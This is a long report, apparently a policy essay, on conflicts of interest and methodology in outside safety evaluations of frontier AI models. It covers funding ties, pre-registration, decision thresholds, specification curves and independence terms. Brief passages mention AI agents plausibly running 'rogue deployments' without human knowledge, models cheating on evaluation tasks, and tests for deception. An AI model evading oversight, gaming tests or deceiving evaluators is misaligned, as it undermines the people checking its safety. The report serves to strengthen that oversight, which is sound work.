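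Launch deadlines can cause errors even when the testers are scrupulous. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from months to days, for its own staff and for outside groups. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

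Automation saves time on running and grading tests, but less on finding out why a model failed, which METR's elicitation procedure requires for every failed run. Palisade needed five weeks to more than double GPT-4o's published score on a hacking benchmark. A team with one week might have reported a much lower score in good faith. The newspaper's account describes conditions that make false reassurance more likely, though it doesn't show that any particular safety judgment was wrong. More recently, OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra for release although AISI had been unable to finish all its tests, though tests can go unfinished for reasons other than a deadline.

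Company testers do not always reach milder conclusions than outside evaluators. With Astra, OpenAI's experts got a working browser attack, while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The targets differed, so the results don't show which team was stricter, but they are hard to explain if OpenAI's testers simply wanted to play down the danger.

### Payment and donations

Some AI companies pay the outsiders who assess them. According to Stan Ventures, which summarised OpenAI's account of its outside testing, OpenAI gives assessors money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to whether the results are favourable. Assessors could still hope that favourable results will lead to another contract.

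In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the company with access to internal systems and information. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, but will fund the evaluation directly because neither is available yet.

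Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, of any customer. That business may matter more to Accenture than the evaluation does. A damning report on Claude would reflect on a product that Accenture's own staff rely on. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the day of the announcement, asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition.

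Evaluators can also receive money from a developer's employees. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received no money from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy bars anyone who works for a developer, or who has a significant financial interest in it directly or through a spouse or dependent, from evaluating its systems. Transluce also discloses relevant funding alongside its findings.

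Employees' donations give a company less leverage than a contract, since no manager can cancel them all at once. Even so, Transluce would lose nearly a third of its revenue if its Anthropic donors lost interest or their wealth shrank. Those donors' motives are also unclear, and some may want strict tests of every company, including their own.

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

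### Free computing and shares

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so refusing cash while taking tokens worth millions of dollars does not make METR financially independent.

The objection is weaker for free tokens used to test a model, because an evaluator has to run the model to test it, much as an inspector has to be let into a factory. But Barnes wrote that several companies also gave METR free access for research outside any particular evaluation. This access is more like a subsidy, and METR would have to replace it if a company took offence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and used its free tokens mostly to analyse data.

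Owning shares creates a conflict of interest even if no money changes hands during the evaluation. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own part of the company they assess. A developer can also own part of an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. Any resulting pressure would be towards a false alarm. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

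Gyges also traces a less direct financial link between Anthropic and METR. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in AI safety, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that RAND's money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Each extra link weakens the pressure, because a METR researcher who wanted to protect this funding would have to believe that a harsh report would lower Anthropic's value, that Coefficient Giving would then give less, and that METR would receive less as a result.

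### Jobs and future access

A job offer can put pressure on an individual evaluator. METR disclosed that one evaluator on its November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. As Bak-Coleman notes, METR still answered "No" to the standard disclosure question about concurrent employment at the company. That answer was accurate, and readers know about the talks only because METR volunteered the information. One person could have had a lot of influence on METR's small team, but part of the team's verdict was still unwelcome to Anthropic.

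Evaluators can feel this pressure without being in talks. Barnes has said that METR's fundraising limits its hiring, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Many of its researchers could presumably earn more by joining a company they assess.

People also move from companies to evaluators. TIME reports that Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. Bak-Coleman mentions a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary, but they may still own shares in it, have friends there or resent it. Evaluators may also have family ties to a company. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined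 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended.

An evaluator's need for future access affects its whole organisation, even if it takes no money from developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Developers therefore decide which assessors return. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Gyges expects METR's staff to know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

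A company that controls which evaluators get access can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four equally skilled evaluators differ only in how strictly they read the same evidence. If the company keeps inviting back the most lenient one, its outside reports will, on average, be about one standard deviation more lenient than the group's typical view.

### From pressure to error

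Leaving selection aside, the argument that pressure leads evaluators to false reassurance has five premises:

1. The evaluator gains something from the company's goodwill.
2. The evaluator expects an unwelcome finding to put that gain at risk.
3. The evidence allows more than one defensible result.
4. The evaluator, knowingly or not, picks a result that suits the company.
5. Nobody corrects it before the company acts on it.

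The gains to evaluators are well documented, as the funding and employment ties show, and so is their room for choice in scoring. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating, and neither way of counting was absurd.

There is much less evidence that evaluators have reason to fear punishment for criticizing developers. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and by August METR staff were working inside Anthropic with far more access. This is only one case, and Anthropic had reasons to be seen accepting criticism. METR also agreed both times that the catastrophic risk was low, probably the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. This agreement is not evidence of bias, since the risk may have been low. But there is not yet a case on record of METR telling Anthropic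 that a model was too dangerous to use.

Outsiders are more likely to correct a lenient result when they can see more of what it was based on. They can rerun a test on a released model, but they can't recheck an assessment based on redacted evidence.

None of these cases shows an evaluator choosing a result because it suited the company. Researchers could test for this directly by comparing evaluators with and without a stake on the same models, preferably assigning them at random. Economists have run an experiment of this kind on pollution auditors.

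### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strip auditors of their licence for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost. Plants under the ordinary system that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

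Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in it for two years and left the rest under the old rules. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
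- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

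Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which made them less likely to attract attention than an implausibly clean result.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, leaving about 6%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cleaned up because they expected more truthful reports to reach the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

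Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the rechecks. Without rechecks, a plant could pay a randomly assigned auditor on the side. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would still have a reason to skip them.

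Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it is closer to AI evaluation in one respect, because a credit rating is a judgment about risk and not a physical measurement.

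### How far Gujarat resembles AI testing

A second team can check a pollution reading by sampling the same outlet, because the reading has a fairly definite right answer. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation has no such answer, and a second team that copied the first team's prompts and token budget would repeat the first team's error and get the same low score. To recheck the score usefully, the second team would have to try to beat it, as outsiders did in Palisade's hacking contests.

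Random assignment also requires a pool of evaluators with similar skills. The Gujarat study had 42 such audit firms in its first year. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. For example, SecureBio would not be a suitable choice for a hacking test, nor Irregular for a virology test. An AI company would also have to give an evaluator it hadn't chosen access to its most closely guarded systems.

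The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so a truthful report had consequences. Most of the evaluations described here were voluntary, and the company that commissioned or permitted the test usually decided what to do with the model. Paying evaluators from a central fund might make their reports more accurate without changing the company's decisions.

The errors also differ in kind. Audit prices in Gujarat suggest that some auditors weren't taking all their readings. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, and their errors would more likely come from many small choices, such as when to stop improving a scaffold. AI evaluators also publish many of their findings under their own names and can gain from a reputation for rigour, whereas the old system in Gujarat rewarded a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat experiment makes it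 credible that letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators can cause large errors, and that better rules can remove most of them, but it gives no estimate of how often AI evaluators err.

### Pressure toward alarm

Financial pressure can also push evaluators towards overstating risk. METR is funded by donations, and its stated mission is to publish evidence that helps the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. Its donors presumably think that catastrophe is a serious possibility. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) opens with the finding that AI agents inside companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without human knowledge. In late 2025 METR was seeking about $5 million for each main line of work, including regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI. Repeated findings of little risk might make that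 money harder to raise.

METR publicises results that make AI look less impressive, even to donors, whom it would supposedly want to alarm. Its *Why donate?* page lists a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

Critics often raise this concern by accusing evaluators of being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for such ties. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators. In a post calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) goes further and alleges that alarm raises Anthropic's value, which then funds more alarm.

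Shared donors and shared beliefs are good reasons to look for shared blind spots. The claim that these ties form a loop is much harder to test, because it can explain almost any result. Critics can say that METR is protecting the value of Anthropic's shares if it reports a low risk, and that it is adding to alarm about AI if it reports a high one. To support the claim, they would need to show that METR's findings depart from the evidence in a consistent way.

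Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models are. A model that can break into computers is probably very good at programming, so a warning about it also advertises it. According to Curi, parts of today's evaluation practice grew out of efforts to market new models. The most convenient message for a company is that its model is dangerously capable and its safeguards are good enough. Evaluators should therefore be as sceptical of impressive claims about danger as of reassuring claims about safeguards.

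In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The warning brought publicity as well as caution. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

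The warning had some basis, since a seven-month lead in exploiting flaws is a plausible reason to give defenders a head start. But finding flaws is a separate skill, and the public evidence of a leap in that skill was much weaker. Readers who took "hacking ability" to cover both could have been more alarmed than that evidence justified. The gain in finding flaws may still be real, and Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't publish. The review therefore can't establish whether Anthropic exaggerated, and even proof that it did would not show that commercial motives were the cause.

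### How evaluators respond

Barnes concedes part of the criticism, writing that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, says that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Readers can then allow for possible bias in METR's judgments, but they can't determine from the disclosure how much to allow for.

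AI companies and safety officials told Axios, which published Curi's report, that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a reasonable argument against excluding everyone with past ties. An evaluator who has never worked with a frontier model may elicit its abilities badly, which also causes false reassurance. The argument is a much weaker defence of current ties, because a person can keep their expertise while selling their shares or postponing job talks until the evaluation is published.

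The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to embed several evaluators with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree. This helps most when the evaluators have different conflicts of interest. Two nonprofits with the same donors and social circle could miss the same things, while a nonprofit, a consultancy and a government institute would each have different reasons for bias.

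AISI argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. A government institute doesn't need a company's fees, and its staff can test for a danger that a company would prefer to ignore. But it still needs access to unreleased models, and it answers to ministers who may want AI companies to invest in their country.

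## Fixing the plan and reporting the whole result

An evaluator under pressure can reach a convenient verdict only if some choices are still open, such as which test to publish, how to count a refusal or where to put the threshold. Several methods limit these choices, whatever the evaluator's motives. The best known is pre-registration, which means recording the tests, the analysis and the decision rule before anyone sees a result.

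### What goes into the plan

The plan for a dangerous-capability evaluation specifies the threat, the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, and the limits on tokens and tools. It also sets out the grading method, the main analysis, how to treat refusals and improper successes, and what action to take for each range of scores. The evaluator then publishes the plan with a date or deposits it with an outsider.

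In an invented example from the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, an evaluator registers in advance how to interpret scores on a multiple-choice laboratory test. A score below the science-undergraduate level of 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and leads to further testing. The two outcomes carry different weight because the test is easier than real laboratory work.

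If a plan turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should still report the planned analysis if possible, add the new one, and state why they changed it and whether they had already seen results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends that evaluators record each change they make to prompts or grading rules as they refine them, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. METR did much the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing the time horizon under its usual rule for cheating and under two alternatives.

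### The record in medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The US opened its public trial registry in 2000, and researchers who had registered a main outcome could no longer switch to whichever one had improved. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat.

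Registration also does little if nobody checks it. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, and 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter.

The evidence from psychology is mixed. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Only 44% of these supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap. *Preregistration in Practice* (Van den Akker and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples but reported positive results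 about as often.

Most of those 193 studies had a plan but no promise from a journal to publish. The contrast suggests that a plan helps most when an outsider has reviewed it and the result will be published whatever it shows. A plan that only the company has seen would probably help much less.

### Plans for models that keep changing

A common objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed plans. By the time a plan is ready, its tests may be too easy and its scaffold out of date, and the model may have a skill that nobody thought to test. An evaluator who stuck to an old scaffold would underestimate what the model can do, which is the error good elicitation is meant to prevent.

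This is a good argument against a plan that lasts a year, but evaluators can write a new plan for each model. Each run of Anthropic's RNA task allowed two hours of tool use, and a given model version does not change between the plan and the run. Evaluators can also leave the set-up open while they work on development tasks, and fix it just before the final test. The parts that most need fixing in advance, such as the threshold and the treatment of refusals, don't depend on the latest scaffold.

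Expert judgment is harder to plan for. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a formula. They suggest that companies publish a non-binding set of results that would indicate a substantial rise in risk. For example, before testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could have stated which expert findings would put the model over the CB-2 threshold.

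The objection remains strong for surprises. If a model does something dangerous that no test covered, the evaluator can't ignore it just because it wasn't in the plan. One reasonable policy is to let unplanned evidence raise the risk estimate immediately, but to require a new planned test before unplanned evidence can lower it. A working attack proves the capability even if no one was looking for it, while it is easy to think of a reassuring explanation after a bad result. The policy will cause some false alarms.

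### From a score to an action

A decision rule connects each possible result with an action. It needs a threshold stated as a test score, a safety margin below the threshold, and a commitment about what happens on either side of the resulting line:

action line = threshold − (allowance for chance + allowance for better elicitation + allowance for progress before the next test)

Suppose the threshold is 60 and chance moves scores by a standard deviation of 4 points. With no margin, a model whose true score is 60 has a 50% chance of scoring lower and not triggering precautions. A 10-point margin, which starts precautions at a score of 50, cuts that chance to 0.6%. However, a safer model with a true score of 52 then has a 69% chance of triggering precautions it may not need. Because a margin reduces false reassurance but increases false alarms, evaluators should decide how much of each they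 accept before they know which models are affected.

Most safety judgments draw on several tests. In another invented example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating human experts on two or more benchmarks or raising novices' success by 30 percentage points. The number of conditions required matters a great deal. The table assumes the conditions are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate.

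| Rule | Dangerous models caught if each condition catches 80% | If each catches 50% | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 94% | 50% | 0.1% |
| At least 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 97% | 23% |

The three-of-five rule works well with strong tests but misses half of the dangerous models when elicitation is weak. An evaluator who doubts the elicitation should require fewer conditions and accept more false alarms.

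### The result under every defensible analysis

A plan names one main analysis, but others may be just as reasonable. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

A specification curve shows this variation within a single report. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), who developed it in *Specification Curve Analysis*, have researchers list every defensible analysis, run them all and plot the results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one shown underneath. Here is an invented example for a hacking test with a threshold of 50%:

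| Attempts per task | Improper successes | Refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Count as failures | Count as failures | 31% |
| One | Count as failures | Rerun | 35% |
| One | Leave out | Count as failures | 37% |
| One | Leave out | Rerun | 41% |
| Best of five | Count as failures | Count as failures | 48% |
| Best of five | Count as failures | Rerun | 52% |
| Best of five | Leave out | Count as failures | 55% |
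| Best of five | Leave out | Rerun | 59% |

The number of attempts changes the score by 17.5 points on average, the treatment of improper successes by 6.5 and the treatment of refusals by 4, so the verdict depends mainly on whether attackers can retry. If they can, only the last four rows are relevant, and three of those are above the threshold.

Five of the eight scores in the table are below 50%, but the result should not be decided by majority, because an evaluator could add four more single-attempt analyses and report that nine of 12 were below the threshold. The plan should therefore list the analyses and give a reason for each.

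Recalculating scores from stored transcripts takes little work. Trying other prompts or scaffolds requires new runs, so testing every combination of three scaffolds, four wordings and two question formats would mean running the whole test 24 times. A curve also can't reveal an error common to every analysis. For example, if the model never had a working debugger, all eight scores are too low.

### A second team and what users achieve

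A second team can repeat the first team's procedure exactly, which catches broken tools and calculation mistakes. It can also test the same claim with its own set-up, which takes more work but can reveal weak elicitation or a poor choice of format.

Reed and colleagues give an example of the latter. OpenAI tested its models o1 and o3 on virology troubleshooting, using questions with one correct option, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to select every correct option. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI's format probably hid the newer model's progress because the easier questions could no longer separate the two.

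Independent checks of published results are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, mostly from public benchmarks rather than dangerous-capability tests. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. These differences show how uncertain a single published score can be, but not that anyone made a mistake, since different settings or chance may explain many of them.

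Two teams can still agree on a test that doesn't predict real use. To check, evaluators have to predict what people will achieve with the model and later compare the prediction with what happened. They can run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. After release, a company can also look at what authorised security testers accomplish. Criminals don't report their successes, so the comparison will always miss some of the most important users.

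Checking such predictions against the results would show how far to trust an evaluator's stated uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% range for each of ten independent predictions. If the ranges are as reliable as stated, there is only about a 1% chance that six or fewer results will fall inside them. An evaluator who gets only six right has good reason to suspect that the ranges were too narrow, and should use wider ones next time.

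### What the reporting standards require

Readers can check these methods only if the report describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts, lists 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum.

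Several criteria address the evaluator's freedom to choose. The report must state which results would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether the evaluator had registered this beforehand. It must give results under other important test conditions or state that nobody tested them. Other criteria cover predictions of near-term performance, disagreements about the results, and how much time evaluators had to interpret the results before release.

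STREAM rates the report and not the evaluation, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes it honestly. It also leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming, which often provide more direct evidence of danger than benchmarks do.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They counted 23 criteria rather than 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI judges. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met. No report met the other seven, which include requirements to give an example question, full details of elicitation and a statement of what would have changed the conclusion.

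Individual tests did worse than this combined figure suggests. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

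Three STREAM authors did this scoring, and the three reports they scored came out before the standard. The companies were among the most open at the time, so the sample doesn't represent the whole industry. Reporting has since improved in places, as the marks in the GPT-6 Astra system card show.

Reuel and colleagues take a broader approach with software that gathers published information into an Evaluation Card, a record of what a benchmark measures, how it was run and what score the model got. The software flags missing documentation, including any settings readers would need to repeat the test. It also shows who reported the score and whether scores from different set-ups are comparable, but it doesn't grade anyone.

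One analysis found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, developers gave none of these settings, and outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

The typical benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation items Reuel and colleagues looked for (10.7%). The figure is low partly because the software had detailed background records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. No card linked to a pre-registered plan. The software may have missed some plans, but a reader of these public records would not find them either.

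US government guidance is voluntary and mostly still in draft. The January 2026 draft from NIST on automated tests covers the choice of goals and benchmarks, the running of the test, and analysis and reporting. A separate report from NIST uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can state the uncertainty in a score more precisely. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

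*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out principles consistent with NIST's January draft. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft but does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it and still have no rule for turning a score into a safety judgment.

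### Keeping dangerous details private

A company can report fully without publishing details that would help someone build a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a company to remove sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. An example question can leave out the pathogen and the genetic changes but still show how much detail an answer needs. Reed and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for commercially valuable elicitation methods, with the independent party confirming that the work followed good practice.

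A company can also prove that it had a plan before the test without publishing it. Before testing, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the plan and would change if anyone altered a word. Later it shows the plan to a reviewer, who recalculates the code to check that it matches. However, a company could publish hashes of five plans and reveal only the one that suits the result. Depositing the plan with an outsider who knows how many plans there are prevents this.

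### A hacking evaluation from plan to verdict

Suppose a company has to judge whether a new model would let people with little training break into the networks of mid-sized businesses. Its evaluators build 130 practice networks, keep 30 for development and 100 for the final test, and file a plan with a government institute. The score is the share of the 100 networks that the model breaks into at least once in ten attempts. Professional testers broke into 60 of them, so the threshold is 60%.

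The margin is 20 points. Eight allow for chance, and the other 12 were added because an outside team got a score 12 points higher than the company did with the company's previous model. A model that scores below 40% gets ordinary safeguards. From 40% to 59%, only verified users may use it for security work. At 60% or above, the company delays the release until outsiders have tested the safeguards. If the score is within five points of 40% or 60%, a second team must test the model, and the higher score counts.

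The evaluators tune the set-up on the development networks, freeze it, and make 1,000 attempts at about $10 each. The model breaks into 34 networks. Reviewers reading the transcripts find that on three of these it had opened a solution left in a settings file, and that a faulty tool had spoiled every attempt on seven other networks. As planned, the evaluators fix both problems and rerun all ten networks. The model breaks into two of the three and four of the seven, for a final score of 37%.

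The specification curve runs from 21%, the average for a single attempt, to 38%, when all three leaked solutions are counted as successes. Every score is below the 40% threshold, so the model would have received ordinary safeguards without a further rule for scores within five points of the threshold. The 37% score triggers that rule, and a second team spends three weeks building its own scaffold and breaks into 51 networks. This shows that the first team's set-up was too weak, which reanalysing its transcripts could not have revealed.

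The company releases the model but limits security work to verified users. It publishes both scores, the ten reruns, the curve and the results that would have led to a different decision. It holds back the most effective prompts, which the institute has read. It also predicts that junior testers using the model will break into no more than 55% of similar networks.

Six months later, 100 verified junior testers have each tried one network, and 64 have succeeded. The 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 73%, so the true rate could still be below 60%. But the prediction looks too low, probably because both teams had tested the model alone and people add their own skills. The company applies the rules for the top band and has outsiders test the safeguards.

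| Step | Error it catches | Cost | Error that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | Moving the threshold or dropping a test | Two weeks before testing | Practice networks unlike real ones |
| Margin of 20 points | Clearing a dangerous model that scores just under 60% | Restrictions on some safe models | A gap larger than the margin |
| Transcript review and reruns | Leaked answers and broken tools | Reading 1,000 transcripts; $1,000 for reruns | Shortcuts that reviewers don't recognise |
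| Specification curve | Picking a convenient analysis | About a day's work | Weak elicitation |
| Second team | Weak elicitation by the first team | Three weeks; $10,000 for runs | Methods that neither team tried |
| Comparison with users | A wrong prediction | Six months with too few precautions | Harm that users hide |

The runs cost about $21,000 in total, which is very little for a company releasing a major model. The plan and the second team also add five weeks before release, and that time is harder to get, given that OpenAI reportedly cut some of its safety testing to days.

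## Rules for independent evaluation

In the hacking example, a second team corrected the company's score and a government institute held its plan. Neither would have helped much if the company had been free to pick a lenient team or stop a team from publishing. Rules for independent evaluation are meant to take these choices away from the company being tested.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce staff will check whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behavior such as deception. The table compares those terms with those of Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic.

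| Part | Full independence would mean | Transluce at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The evaluator's income doesn't depend on the company or the result | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Anthropic pays |
| Control | The company doesn't own, manage or staff the evaluator | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends | A separate company, but with other large business ties to Anthropic |
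| Access | The evaluator sees what the company's own risk staff see | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | Comparable to an employee's |
| Choice of questions | The evaluator decides what to test and how | An agreed topic, partly with Transluce's own tools | Agreed areas: attacks on models, alignment and safeguards |
| Right to publish | The evaluator releases findings and evidence without permission | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | No standard yet for what to report |

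Transluce does better on financial independence, and Accenture does better on access. Weaknesses in these two areas cause different errors. An evaluator with too little access may miss a dangerous behavior, while one that depends on the company's money may find it and explain it away.

The limit on publishing matters most for models that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released. Transluce can't publish it if it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in such a model. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over OpenAI will read it. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI declined, and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

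An evaluator gains less from choosing the test questions if the company can read them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that evaluators who test a model through its owner's service let the owner read their prompts, and that companies almost never give evaluators the model itself instead. In August 2026, a team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which develops privacy software, published a "double-blind" method meant to keep both the prompts and the model secret. The team ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and has yet to show that it works for the large models that matter most.

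### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and letter

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist for outside evaluations. Evaluators are therefore writing their own rules, which is common in a new profession but gives them a reason to avoid rules that would exclude them.

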